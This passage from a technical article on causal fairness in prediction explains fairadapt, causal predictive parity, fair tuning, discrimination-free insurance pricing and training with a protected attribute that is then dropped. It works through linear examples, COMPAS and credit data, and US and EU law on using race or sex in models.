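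When the groups' marks have different spreads, fairadapt gives different results from adding the difference in averages. Suppose that, in one department, women's marks are spread evenly between 40 and 60 and men's between 50 and 90. A woman with 55 is at the 75th percentile, so fairadapt gives her 80. Adding the difference in averages, 20 points, would give her 75. If the mark affects a later variable, such as a tutor's recommendation, fairadapt recalculates that variable using the adjusted mark.

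Step 4 assumes that the woman would have had the same rank if she had been a man. Plečko and Meinshausen call this the *quantile preservation assumption* and say that it can't be tested even in principle, because nobody can observe the same person as both a woman and a man. They defend it by arguing that matching ranks changes the data as little as possible and preserves the order of people with the same causes. The noise terms may also stand for things like genes and parenting that would have been the same either way. They also think it would be hard to justify moving very successful people to a lower rank.

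Only the point about genes and parenting is relevant to whether the assumption is true, and it isn't always convincing. For example, if readers reward assertive writing in men and penalize it in women, the women at the top of their group will tend to be unassertive, and they would have ranked lower among men if they had been men.

Even if the assumption is false, the predictions have the same distribution for both sexes when the resolving variables are held fixed, provided the graph is right and the estimates are accurate. But the claim about individuals, that a particular woman gets the score she would have got as a man, no longer holds.

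Variables with only a few values cause a more practical problem. Suppose that 50% of the baseline group have a diploma and 40% of the other group do. To match them, fairadapt has to give a diploma to one in six of those in the other group who lack one. Nothing in the data ranks these people, so it chooses them at random, and two identical applicants can get different predictions. Plečko and Meinshausen note that giving each person the average instead, a sixth of a diploma, would leave a yes-or-no classifier unable to tell them apart. With a finer measurement, such as an exam mark, fairadapt doesn't have to choose at random.

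The choice of baseline matters too. A predictor of reoffending will give lower risk estimates if it adjusts everyone to the white baseline rather than the black one. Only people outside the baseline group face the lottery. Plečko and Meinshausen think this might be acceptable as positive discrimination if the baseline is the advantaged group. They also suggest adjusting the data to each baseline in turn and averaging the two predictions.

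For five 30-year-old non-white men in the COMPAS data, adjusting to the white baseline changed the number of prior offences as follows:

| Prior offences recorded | After adjustment |
|---|---|
| 4 | 3 |
| 8 | 5 |
| 17 | 13 |
| 20 | 11 |
| 15 | 9 |

The man with 20 offences ends up below the man with 17. He also had two juvenile felonies, which the adjustment reduced to none. Twenty offences is presumably less unusual among people with that history, so his rank started lower. Plečko and Meinshausen suggest that figures like these could explain a prediction to the person concerned, but a statement such as "you would have had 11 offences if you were white" depends on the untestable assumption.

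### How strong the permitted influence should be

The constraint λ_A = −λ_X α_X removes the unresolved influence but doesn't limit the resolved influence. R = 10E would satisfy it. Even an honest designer can overshoot. In the running model, fitting the predictor to the original outcomes under this constraint gives R = 1.5E + X − A, because E picks up some of the influence of A that remains in Y. Raising A by one unit then raises R by 2.5 through E, although it raises Y by only 2 through E. (Adjusting the outcomes as well, as in step 5, gives the right weights.)

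Plečko and Bareinboim propose a rule for this, *causal predictive parity*. A permitted path should carry the same effect in the prediction as in the outcome. With a single resolving variable, this means

average of [R(a′, E(a′)) − R(a′, E(a))] = average of [Y(a′, E(a′)) − Y(a′, E(a))]

R = E + X − A satisfies this, since a one-unit change in A gives 2 on both sides. The idea comes from ordinary predictive parity. Plečko and Bareinboim split any gap in outcomes between groups with the same prediction into two terms, one that depends on how A affects Y and one that the designer controls. The gap vanishes only if these terms cancel, so the prediction has to reflect A's effect on the outcome. Their rule applies this reasoning to one path at a time.

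To audit a predictor, they check that each permitted effect is the same for R as for Y, and that every other effect on R is zero. They try this on COMPAS, which the company Northpointe developed. They suppose a court has ruled that business necessity covers only the part of the association between race and reoffending that is due to age and sex. The table compares non-white with white defendants, in percentage points with 95% confidence intervals. Positive numbers mean more reoffending, recorded or predicted, among non-white defendants.

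| Effect | Recorded reoffending | Northpointe's predictions | Predictions using fairadapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | −0.08 ± 2.59 | 6 ± 2.96 | −0.72 ± 1.11 |
| Through offence records | 5.06 ± 1.24 | 7.73 ± 1.53 | 0.25 ± 1.98 |
| Associated with age and sex | 3.17 ± 1.53 | 3.75 ± 1.58 | 2.75 ± 1.22 |

Northpointe's predictions fail on both forbidden effects. The direct effect is especially hard to defend because the recorded outcomes show no comparable effect. The fairadapt predictions pass all three checks.

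Matching the outcome is a sensible default, but like equalized odds, it makes the predictor reproduce any bias in the outcome records, such as the effect of uneven policing.

### From scores to decisions

A score that satisfies causal predictive parity can lead to decisions that violate it. *Mind the Gap* (Plecko and Bareinboim, 2024) describes a hypothetical company that used to hire 49% of its female applicants and 51% of its male applicants. If sex is the only input, the best score is 0.49 for every woman and 0.51 for every man. If the company then hires everyone who scores at least 0.5, it hires all of the men and none of the women, which widens the gap in hiring rates from 2 percentage points to 100.

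The same can happen along a permitted path. In a variation on their next example, 70% of men and 50% of women have a PhD, and the company has been hiring 60% of applicants with a PhD and 10% of the others. If sex affects hiring only through the PhD, the company has been hiring 45% of men and 35% of women. If it now hires everyone whose predicted chance of being hired is above 50%, it hires exactly the people with PhDs, and the gap doubles from 10 points to 20.

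Plecko and Bareinboim call the difference between the decision and the score the *margin complement*. For the men in the company's first system, it is 1 − 0.51 = 0.49. They use it to define two degrees of permission:

- **Weak business necessity:** the path's effect on the score must equal its effect on the outcome, and the cutoff must not add to or reduce that effect.
- **Strong business necessity:** the score must meet the same requirement, but the cutoff may change the effect by any amount.

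Strong business necessity therefore gives the company more freedom, and the PhD cutoff is acceptable under it but not under weak business necessity. When this distinction was applied to COMPAS, race had a smaller effect through offence records on the score than on recorded reoffending, but a 50% cutoff widened the gap again. A regulator who approves a variable as resolving should probably say whether the approval is under weak or strong necessity.

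### When both requirements can't be met

Plečko and Bareinboim show that a predictor can always satisfy causal predictive parity, whose conditions concern averages. Edström and colleagues have a stricter requirement: a permitted variable must have exactly the right effect at every combination of inputs, and the direct effect of A must be zero everywhere. Their theorem gives the conditions under which this is possible.

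Let m(a, e, z) be the expected outcome for someone with A = a, E = e and other direct causes z. The arrow A → Y is forbidden and E → Y is permitted, so the predictor R = f(a, e, z) has to meet two conditions:

∂f/∂a = 0

∂f/∂e = ∂m/∂e

Such a predictor exists if and only if

∂²m/∂a∂e = 0

In words, the effect of E on the expected outcome must not depend on A.

If f meets both conditions, it doesn't depend on a, so neither does its slope in e. That slope equals ∂m/∂e, so ∂m/∂e can't depend on a either. Conversely, if ∂²m/∂a∂e = 0, the expected outcome splits into a sum, g(e, z) + h(a, z). Replacing a with a constant c gives the predictor R = g(e, z) + h(c, z), which doesn't change with a and has the right slope in e.

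The condition fails if the expected outcome is E + AE, which has the same interaction as the earlier example, where readers consider the department only when they mark men's statements. R = 2E satisfies the average version of the rule if we measure the effect through E with A set to the men's value. But this R is wrong for every woman, because E has no effect on her expected outcome. Choosing a baseline in Fairadapt is the same kind of choice.

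Edström and colleagues outline a proof that, if the forbidden path is indirect, it is enough for one variable along it, other than A, to be free of the interaction. In the running model, A and E add up in the equation for X, so the designer can repair X first, even if X and E interact in their effect on Y.

### Fair tuning

When no perfect predictor exists, Edström and colleagues look for a compromise by a method they call *fair tuning*. They first train a neural network, R₀, without any fairness constraint. They then make a copy, R, and continue training it to minimize the average of

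(R − R₀)² + s · |∂R/∂A| + t · |∂R/∂E − ∂R₀/∂E|

The first term keeps the new predictions close to the old ones. The second penalizes any direct influence of A, and the third penalizes changes to the effect of a permitted variable. The designer chooses s and t to decide which matters more. The formula uses R₀ in place of the true outcome, so if R₀ has learned the wrong effect for E, fair tuning will preserve the mistake.

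They tested the method on simulated data in which the theorem rules out a perfect solution:

Y = A × Z × E + N_Y

Here A affects E, and Z is a background variable that shares a hidden cause with A. The effect of E on Y is A × Z, so it depends on A. The simulation used 500 datasets at each of six noise levels, with 1,000 training cases and 1,000 test cases. Raising both penalties a hundredfold reduced the direct influence of A but didn't bring the effects of E and Z any closer to their true values. In a similar simulation with an additive outcome, both improved. On the multiplicative data without noise, none of the 1,024 tested combinations of penalties between 0 and 100 came close to satisfying both requirements.

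Fair tuning still predicted better here than a network with a large penalty on direct influence alone, though it left more of that influence in place. Replacing A with its average in R₀ did badly, as expected, since that average is zero and any product containing A becomes zero for everyone.

Edström and colleagues also applied fair tuning to COMPAS, treating race, sex and age as protected attributes. They forbade their direct effects on reoffending but permitted effects through prior offences and the seriousness of the charge. The table gives averages over 1,000 resamples of the data. The last two columns show slopes on the log-odds scale, and lower is better.

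| Predictor | Accuracy | Direct influence left | Change in permitted effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained (R₀) | 69% | 0.60 | 0 by definition |
| s = 10, t = 10 | 66% | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| s = 10, t = 1 | 65% | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| s = 10, t = 0 | 64% | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| Protected attributes set to typical values | 63% | 0.00 | 0.34 |

The four constrained predictors are about equally accurate but differ much more in how far they distort the permitted effects. Allowing a direct influence of 0.06, a tenth of the original, reduces this distortion from 0.38 to 0.05. A court might not accept any direct influence of race, even in return for less distortion.

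The 0.06 may also be too low. Race and sex have only two values in these data, and a slope measured at those values can miss how the network's output changes between them. When Edström and colleagues switched each person's recorded race, the output of the predictor with s = t = 10 changed by 0.08 on average, compared with a slope of 0.02. For sex, the average change was 0.11 and the slope was 0.01. They recommend penalizing the effect of the switch itself if that is what the designer cares about. Fair tuning is better suited to continuous attributes like age, since they designed it for those.

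### Generated text

*Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko, 2026) extends this approach to text. Suppose an analyst asks a language model for stories about fictional job applicants and specifies each applicant's sex and age. The model has to invent an education, a job and a salary, and each of these can affect the next. The analyst might accept a salary gap that arises through education, but no other effect of sex. As in the 2017 definition, a path is permitted if it contains at least one approved variable.

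Their method uses fairadapt to adjust data from a population survey, draws the applicant's details from the adjusted data, and tells the model to write a story containing them. They tested it with four models of between 4 and 31 billion parameters, on three US surveys and one synthetic population. When they removed every effect, the 95% confidence interval for the remaining gap included zero in all 20 comparisons. When they permitted effects through education in the synthetic population, a larger salary gap remained, as intended.

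The method leaves the models as biased as before, because the survey data and the adjustment determine the details and the model only writes them up. It therefore needs suitable data and a believable graph, as fairadapt does. If the protected attribute affects a direct cause of an approved variable, the analyst also has to approve that cause to be sure of identifying the permitted effects without stronger assumptions. In the earlier example, hobbies influence the choice of department, so approving the department would mean approving the hobbies too.

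## Using the attribute in training but not in prediction

Many organizations know the sex or race of people in their past records but can't use it as an input when making predictions about new applicants. A designer can still use this attribute, A, to fit the predictor. In the running model, this corrects an error in the weight on E, but it doesn't make X usable again.

### Why E gets a weight of 2.5

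In the running model, E = A + N_E, X = A + E + N_X and Y = E + X + N_Y. Raising E by one unit raises Y by 2, half of it directly and half through X. Suppose the designer drops X, as the 2017 paper requires, and fits Y to E alone. Substituting for X gives

Y = 2E + A + N_X + N_Y

The regression has no column for A, but men tend to have higher values of E, so E partly stands in for it. Least squares gives E a weight of

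2 + Cov(E, A) / Var(E) = 2 + ½ = 2.5

Statisticians call this *omitted-variable bias*. The extra ½ comes from the readers' preference for the way men write. The designer deleted that preference along with X, but the regression put part of it back through E.

R = 2.5E passes the path check because its only input is a resolving variable. But men now score 5 points higher than women on average, while department choice accounts for only 4 of the 6 points by which their outcomes differ. A man who applies to a department that mostly women choose also gets a lower score than his department justifies, because low values of E are associated with being a woman.

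Žliobaitė (2017), in *Fairness-aware machine learning*, gives an example with an invented society where

salary = 1000 + 100 × (years of education) − 500 (if an immigrant)

Fitting salary to education alone, using data on ten people, gives 602 + 128 × (years of education). A year of education appears to be worth 128 instead of 100, because the immigrants in the data average 4 years of education and the natives 6.6. The fitted model predicts that the average native earns 333 more than the average immigrant, although education explains a gap of only 260. Collecting more data doesn't remove this bias, which disappears only if the attribute has no effect of its own on salary or no correlation with education.

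The bias can also make a legitimate weight too small. In a linear simulation by Edström and colleagues, A lowers the outcome directly, while E and a background variable Z, both correlated with A, raise it:

Y = −A + E + Z + N_Y

The true slopes for A, E and Z are therefore −1, 1 and 1, and an unconstrained neural network estimated them closely. Edström and colleagues then penalized the direct influence of A but left out the fair-tuning term that protects the permitted effects. The slope for A rose to 0, as intended, but the slopes for E and Z fell to about 0.5 each, because training had shifted A's negative effect onto them. An exact regression of Y on E and Z would give 0.4 and 0.8, so the even split probably results partly from how they trained the network. This network predicted Y better than the fair-tuned ones that kept the slopes for E and Z closer to 1. A designer who judges predictors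 by their accuracy on the original outcomes will therefore tend to choose the wrong one.

### Fitting with A, then dropping it

The remedy is to include A in the regression and remove its term afterwards. In the running model, regressing Y on E and A gives 2E + A. Replacing the A term with a constant leaves R = 2E plus that constant, so E has its correct weight again.

In the salary example, the full regression recovers the original equation, and the designer must choose a constant to replace the −500 term for immigrants. Choosing 0 treats the natives' pay as correct, and −500 treats the immigrants' pay as correct. Žliobaitė suggests the average over the data, which is −250 here because half of the people are immigrants, giving 750 + 100 × (years of education). The choice of constant can't change anyone's rank, but it matters a great deal if the output is a wage or a price.

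Economists had proposed much the same method earlier. Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, considered variables like postcodes and credit scores, which help predict outcomes but also correlate with race. Their method fits a model that includes the prohibited characteristics, then averages over those characteristics when predicting. This eliminates the proxy effects without the loss of accuracy that comes from banning variables like postcodes.

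Mathias Lindholm, Ronald Richman, Andreas Tsanakas and Mario Wüthrich developed the idea for insurance in 2022, under the name *discrimination-free insurance pricing*. *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022) sets out the three prices they compare. If m(a, e) is the expected cost of a customer with A = a and E = e, the prices are

best-estimate price = m(a, e)

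unawareness price = Σ_a m(a, e) · P(A = a | E = e)

discrimination-free price = Σ_a m(a, e) · P(A = a)

An insurer that leaves A out of its data gets the unawareness price. This price weights each group's prediction by the probability that the customer belongs to that group given E, which amounts to inferring A from E. In the running model with normal noise, 88% of people with E = 1 are men. The unaware prediction for them is 2.76, of which 0.76 comes from that inference. The discrimination-free formula uses the same group weights for everyone, so it gives 2.

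These group weights affect only the constant term if A adds a fixed amount to the outcome. They matter more if A changes the effect of E. In the earlier example where the expected outcome is E + AE, the averaged prediction is E if half of the people are men, but 1.6E if 80% are. An insurer can also choose other weights, for example to make the prices unbiased overall.

Edström and colleagues tested a simple version of this method, which gives the trained network the average value of A in place of each person's own value. In their linear simulation, it removed the direct influence of A completely and kept the slopes for E and Z close to their true values. But the method depends on the accuracy of the underlying regression. If something unrecorded affects both E and Y, the weight on E will still be wrong even with A in the model.

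### What dropping A leaves behind

Suppose the designer keeps X, fits Y to E, X and A, and then drops A. In the running model, A affects Y only through E and X, so its coefficient is 0 once both are in the regression. Dropping A therefore leaves the predictor unchanged at R = E + X, and the unresolved influence along A → X → R is not reduced.

Fitting a model with A and then dropping A for prediction removes only the influence that reaches Y without passing through any of the predictor's inputs. The readers' preference reaches Y through X, so the regression attributes it to X. A zero coefficient on the protected attribute is therefore no evidence that a predictor is fair.

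The averaging removes the guess about A, which actuaries call indirect or proxy discrimination, but if an insurer used X to set prices in the running model, A's indirect causal effect would remain. Descriptions of the method sometimes overstate what it removes. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025), for example, says that the discrimination-free premium removes "both the direct and indirect causal effects" of sensitive attributes. An insurer that objects to a causal path through one of its own rating factors needs a path-specific method, such as the one Araiza Iturria and colleagues applied to insurance in 2024.

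The designer should therefore first remove the inputs that fail the path check, then fit the rest together with A, and only then drop A. The table shows what each level of access allows in the running model.

| Access to A | Predictor | Resolved influence | Unresolved influence | Weight on N_X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5E | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Training only, X removed first | 2E | 2 | 0 | 0 |
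| Training only, X kept | E + X | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Training and prediction | E + X − A | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Access to the attribute during training is enough to determine the weight on E, but recovering N_X requires either access to it at prediction or a second feature that cancels the bias in X.

### Training for equal results

Most of the early methods that used A only in training aimed instead for demographic parity, which means that groups get similar results. They adjusted the predictor to achieve this, then withheld A from it at prediction time. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, call these methods *disparate learning processes* and argue that they still treat people differently according to sex or race, through features that correlate with it.

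Lipton and colleagues' first example uses simulated hiring records for 2,000 people. The employer had considered only work experience, which averaged about 11 years for men and about 5 for women. Women also had longer hair. A method of this kind raised the women's hiring rate to 105% of the men's, partly by giving credit for long hair. Several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience lost jobs they would otherwise have got, and some long-haired men with less experience gained jobs.

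The second example used real records of about 9,000 applicants to a master's program in computer science, so it avoids the objection that no sensible employer would collect data on hair. The university had admitted men and women at nearly the same rate, so Lipton and colleagues introduced a bias by relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. The other features, such as country and field of interest, were only weakly related to sex. Given a random man and a random woman, a model correctly identified which was which 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Even so, the method changed its decisions largely according to whether an applicant's other features resembled those of men or women. It rejected 43 students whom an unconstrained predictor would have admitted, including five women whose features resembled men's.

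The alternative is to use A openly and give each group its own cutoff. Lipton and colleagues prove that, for any given pair of acceptance rates, separate cutoffs are at least as accurate as any predictor that doesn't take A as an input. Separate cutoffs also preserve the ranking within each group. The next table compares the two approaches on five public datasets. Each figure is the protected group's rate of positive predictions as a percentage of the other group's, so 100% means equal rates. The predictors in the last two columns are equally accurate.

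| Prediction | Protected attribute | Unconstrained | A in training only | Separate cutoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | Sex | 31% | 29% | 53% |
| Customer subscribes | Marital status | 82% | 102% | 100% |
| Credit card default | Sex | 88% | 85% | 100% |
| Employee leaves | Marital status | 65% | 69% | 100% |
| Customer leaves | Marital status | 49% | 84% | 100% |

These results probably exaggerate what is lost by hiding A. Lipton and colleagues tested only one algorithm, which relies on an approximation and often can't reach equal rates. On the credit data, it made both accuracy and the ratio worse, which a better algorithm would have avoided.

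The theoretical part of their argument has held up well. Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, derive the most accurate classifier that keeps the gap in acceptance rates below a chosen limit when A is available only in training. If the two groups are the same size, it accepts a person when

P(Y = 1 | features) > ½ + t(2q − 1)

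Here q is the probability, given a person's features, that they belong to the group with A = 1, and t depends on the limit. With t = 0.1, an applicant needs a 58% chance of success if their application looks 90% likely to be a man's, but only 42% if it looks 10% likely to be. A woman whose application looks 90% likely to be a man's also needs 58%.

Divol and Gaucher (2024), in *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*, prove a similar result for numerical predictions with two groups. The best predictor that satisfies demographic parity without taking A as an input depends on a person's expected outcome and an estimate of which group they belong to. It generally doesn't rank people by expected outcome. They describe this as implementing disparate treatment indirectly.

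The predictor derived earlier from the running model, R = E − ½X, is of this kind. It lowers the score of anyone who writes a better statement.

None of this counts against fitting with A and then dropping it. That method doesn't aim for equal results, so it doesn't require guessing anyone's sex. In the running model, the predictor that relies on such a guess is R = 2.5E, which the designer gets by leaving A out of training.

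### Permission to audit and permission to predict

US law mostly restricts the use of A in decisions. The ban on disparate treatment forbids employers to decide by race or sex, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to do so. Regulation B, which implements that act, also generally forbids lenders to ask applicants about their race or sex. The main exception is home loans, where lenders have to record the answers for monitoring. For many other loans, a lender has no reliable record of A to train with, so it is likely to end up with the equivalent of 2.5E. Žliobaitė warned about this result, arguing that developers can't guarantee non-discrimination if the law stops them from collecting the data.

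It is less clear whether an employer may train with A. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven for throwing out a promotion exam after seeing the results by race. But the Court also said that employers may consider in advance how to design a test that gives people of every race a fair opportunity. Lipton and colleagues liken training with A to this kind of test design, though they warn that a method can meet the technical criterion and still break the law. The comparison seems stronger for fitting a model with A and then dropping A, which uses A only to measure the effect of E correctly, than for repeatedly adjusting a predictor until its results are even across groups.

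Disparate impact has been the main legal reason to audit results by group, and the federal government has been abandoning that doctrine since 2025. An executive order of April 2025 directed agencies to remove it from their guidance, regulations and enforcement, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, by the National Consumer Law Center, which opposes the change. A year later the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed the "effects test" that had been in Regulation B since 1977. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) reports that the bureau received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed. The rule took effect on July 21, 2026. The Federal Trade Commission had stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims by August, according to Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate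 impact* (2026).

The same rule makes it harder for lenders to use A in their decisions. Lenders could previously run special purpose credit programs, which offer loans to groups with limited access to credit. Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations* explains that the rule prohibits or restricts programs that target customers by characteristics such as race, sex or religion. Volkova (2026) reports in *Federal agencies reverse Biden-era credit guidance* that seven federal agencies also withdrew 2022 guidance that encouraged these programs. Lenders therefore have less reason to audit with A than in 2024, and fewer lawful ways to predict with it.

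The change may not last. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), says it is unclear whether courts will accept the bureau's reading of the act. On October 29, 2026, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued to overturn the rule, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), an announcement from NCLC, which represents them. This is the second such suit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. In employment, Congress wrote disparate impact into the statute in 1991. Workers can therefore still sue even if federal agencies won't, so an employer that stops auditing because the agencies have lost interest is taking a risk.

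The European Union's AI Act gives a limited permission to use sensitive data against bias. Article 10(5) of the 2024 text lets providers of high-risk AI systems process special categories of personal data, such as ethnicity, religion and health, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. A provider has to meet these conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not do the job.
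- The provider limits reuse of the data and protects it with measures such as pseudonymization.
- Only authorized people have access, and nobody passes the data to other parties.
- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends.
- The provider records why it needed the data.

Sex and age are not special categories, so ordinary data protection rules apply to them. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the permission to other AI systems and to the organizations that use them, so anyone relying on the article should check its current wording.

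Article 10(5) fits an audit well, and it also seems to fit a designer who includes ethnicity in a regression to get the other weights right. It fits the predictor R = E + X − A badly, because that predictor needs every new applicant's ethnicity for as long as it is in use, whereas under the article the provider is supposed to finish the correction and delete the data.

Prince and Schwarcz, in the *Iowa Law Review*, suggest making the first kind of access compulsory. Their proposals include requiring firms to collect and disclose data on protected groups, and requiring statistical models that isolate the predictive power of the variables nobody objects to. One way to build such a model is to fit it with A and then drop A. This method requires A only for past cases, so an organization could keep the attribute in a separate file, accessible to its auditors and model builders but not to the people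 who make decisions.

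## What the constraint costs in a linear model and in real data

Removing an influence can never lower the best achievable error on the recorded outcomes, because an unconstrained predictor could always make the same predictions as a constrained one. The increase in the best achievable error is the *excess loss*. For numerical predictions, the usual measure of error is mean squared error, the average of (Y − R)².

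You can work this out by hand in the running model. Written in terms of A and the noise, the outcome is

Y = 3A + 2N_E + N_X + N_Y

A and the noise terms are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, so a predictor's error is the sum of the squared coefficients left after subtracting the predictor from Y. For example, R = 2E equals 2A + 2N_E, which leaves A + N_X + N_Y and an error of 3.

| What the designer does | Predictor | Remainder, Y − R | Mean squared error |
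|---|---|---|---|
| Applies no constraint | E + X | N_Y | 1 |
| Removes unresolved influence using A, refits the weights | 1.5E + X − A | ½A − ½N_E + N_Y | 1.5 |
| Removes unresolved influence using A, keeps E's true effect | E + X − A | A + N_Y | 2 |
| Drops X, refits the weight | 2.5E | ½A − ½N_E + N_X + N_Y | 2.5 |
| Drops X, keeps E's true effect | 2E | A + N_X + N_Y | 3 |
| Removes all influence of A using A | E + X − 3A | 3A + N_Y | 10 |
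| Removes all influence of A without using A | E − ½X | 3A + 1.5N_E + 1.5N_X + N_Y | 14.5 |
| Gives everyone the same score | a constant | 3A + 2N_E + N_X + N_Y | 15 |

Without access to A at prediction, the designer has to drop X. This raises the error from 1.5 to 2.5 if the weights are refitted, and from 2 to 3 if E keeps its true effect. The increase of 1 in both cases is the variance of N_X, the individual part of the mark. Refitting lowers the error by 0.5 whether or not A is available, but only because E then acts as a proxy for A.

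Removing all influence of A reduces accuracy much more, because two thirds of that influence is resolved. It also makes access to A more useful. A predictor with access to A captures all 5 units of variance that N_E and N_X together contribute to Y. The best linear predictor without access to A captures only half a unit, and does so by giving X a negative weight even though a better mark raises Y.

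Divol and Gaucher note that when A is an input, the best predictor that satisfies demographic parity keeps everyone's rank within their own group. In the running model, E + X − 3A ranks the men, and the women, in the same order as E + X. By contrast, the correlation between E − ½X and E + X within each sex is only 0.32.

### When the resolving variable is missing

These figures are for a predictor that can use E. If the admissions office deletes the department from each file, the best unconstrained predictor is 1.5X, with an error of 1.5. Removing E raises the error by only half a unit because X already contains most of what E would add.

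With A as an input, the designer can still remove the unresolved influence by using 2(X − A). The remainder is A − N_X + N_Y, so the error is 3. Without A, the designer has to drop X, which leaves no inputs, so the error is 15. Access to A now reduces the error by 12 instead of 1. An organization that can't use A therefore has a strong reason not to delete a resolving variable, even one that seems to add little to an unconstrained predictor.

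### Dividing the cost between paths

If several paths are under dispute, a designer may want to know what closing each one would cost. Plečko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, define the *path-specific excess loss* as the increase in error when a designer removes one more effect from a predictor. In the 2017 paper's letters, their linear example is

X = βA + N_X

Y = αA + γX + N_Y

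A is now 0 or 1, with probability ½ each, and the noise terms have variances σ_X² and σ_Y². The unconstrained predictor is αA + γX, with an error of σ_Y². Removing the direct effect leaves γX and adds α²/2 to the error. The indirect effect is the weight on X times β, so to remove it as well, the designer has to set that weight to zero, which makes the predictor zero for everyone.

The error of this last predictor is the average of Y². Substituting for X gives Y = (α + βγ)A + γN_X + N_Y, and A² averages ½, so the error is

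(α + βγ)²/2 + γ²σ_X² + σ_Y²

Multiplied out, this formula has the term αβγ where the one printed in the paper has αβγ/2. The paper's appendix replaces the average of A times X, which is β/2, with the product of their separate averages, which is β/4. If every coefficient and variance is 1, the error is 4, but the printed formula gives 3.5. The paper's general results don't depend on this formula.

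The term (α + βγ)²/2 comes from the difference between the groups. It would be half as large if the predictors included a constant. The term γ²σ_X² is innocent variation, meaning differences between people that affect the outcome but have nothing to do with A. The predictor loses it only because it can't use X. A designer could keep it with γ(X − βA), which equals γN_X, but this predictor has a direct effect of −βγ and an indirect effect of βγ. These effects cancel, but the constraint requires each to be zero. Likewise, the two effects cancel in E + X − 3A, which has an error of 10, while both are zero for the constant, which has an error of 15.

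The error added by removing a path depends on which paths the designer has already removed. When every coefficient and variance equals 1, removing the direct effect first adds 0.5 to the error, and then removing the indirect effect adds 2.5. In the opposite order, each removal adds 1.5. Plečko and Bareinboim average over all the orders, which gives 1 for the direct effect and 2 for the indirect effect. This average is the *Shapley value*, a standard way of dividing a joint total among its contributors. Removing either effect narrows the gap between the groups by 1, so removing the direct effect narrows it twice as much per unit of added error.

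### Costs in salary, reoffending and credit data

Plečko and Bareinboim applied this method to three real datasets, training a neural network for each combination of direct, indirect and spurious effects to remove. Any effect they kept had to match the same effect in the outcome, as causal predictive parity requires.

The first dataset contained the salaries of government employees from 2018 US census data, with sex as the protected attribute. Removing the indirect effect, which runs through family status, education and work, raised the error most. Removing the direct effect reduced the salary gap most per unit of added error.

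For the other two datasets, they measured accuracy by AUROC, the chance that a predictor ranks a random person who reoffends or defaults above a random person who doesn't. The table shows the approximate averages.

| Data | Effect removed | Loss of AUROC | Reduction in the gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, by race | Direct | Negligible | Not stated |
| COMPAS, by race | Indirect, through offence records | 12% | 5% |
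| COMPAS, by race | Spurious, through age and sex | 6% | 3% |
| Credit card default, by sex | Direct | Not clearly different from 0 | Not clearly different from 0 |
| Credit card default, by sex | Indirect, through finances, work and family | 5% | 1.5% |
| Credit card default, by sex | Spurious, through age | Not clearly different from 0 | Not clearly different from 0 |

Removing the indirect effect hurt prediction the most in all three datasets. The linear example suggests that one reason is the large amount of variation in offence records and payment histories that doesn't come from race or sex. A predictor may lose some of this variation when it has to stop passing on the influence of race or sex through those variables, while direct effects contain no such variation to lose.

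The measured losses in predictive performance may be underestimates. Plečko and Bareinboim strengthened the constraint until statistical tests on held-out data no longer detected a violation. These tests can miss a violation in a small dataset, so a predictor may pass before it has lost as much performance as full compliance would require.

Some earlier studies found that enforcing fairness barely reduces accuracy. Plečko and Bareinboim point out that these studies often used criteria such as equalized odds, which a perfect predictor satisfies automatically. Meeting such a criterion may therefore reduce accuracy only slightly when the predictions are already good. But removing a causal effect that is present in the outcome would make even a perfect predictor less accurate.

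The loss in predictive performance doesn't determine which paths should be closed. In the paper's COMPAS scenario, a team proposes to keep only the influence through offence records, which the hypothetical court in the researchers' earlier analysis did not allow. In the credit scenario, the bank keeps the indirect effect because it decided that spending behaviour is a justifiable basis for prediction. It would presumably have defended this decision whether removing the effect lowered AUROC by 1% or by 5%.

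### The price of removing every influence

Kusner and colleagues' criterion of *counterfactual fairness* requires that each person's prediction would have had the same distribution if their protected attribute had been different. It forbids resolved influence too. In the running model, we compute the counterfactual by changing A, keeping the person's noise terms and recalculating E and X.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions*, found the smallest loss of accuracy with which a predictor can meet this requirement. In the running model, if a man had been a woman, his E would have been 2 lower and his X 4 lower, so the unconstrained prediction would have been 6 lower. A fair predictor has to give both versions of him the same score, and the best choice is the average of the two predictions, weighted by group size. This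 average is E + X − 3 for a man and E + X + 3 for a woman, so the predictor is E + X − 3A.

If p is the share of men, each man's score moves by 1 − p times the gap between the two predictions, and each woman's moves by p times the gap. Squaring these and averaging over everyone gives

excess loss = p(1 − p) × average of (gap)²

In the running model, this is ¼ × 6² = 9, which matches the increase from 1 to 10 in the table. The formula requires that the noise be independent of A and that a person's features and A together determine the noise behind those features. For yes-or-no outcomes, Zhou and colleagues prove a similar result with a different measure of error, where the excess loss is the amount of information A provides about Y once you know the noise.

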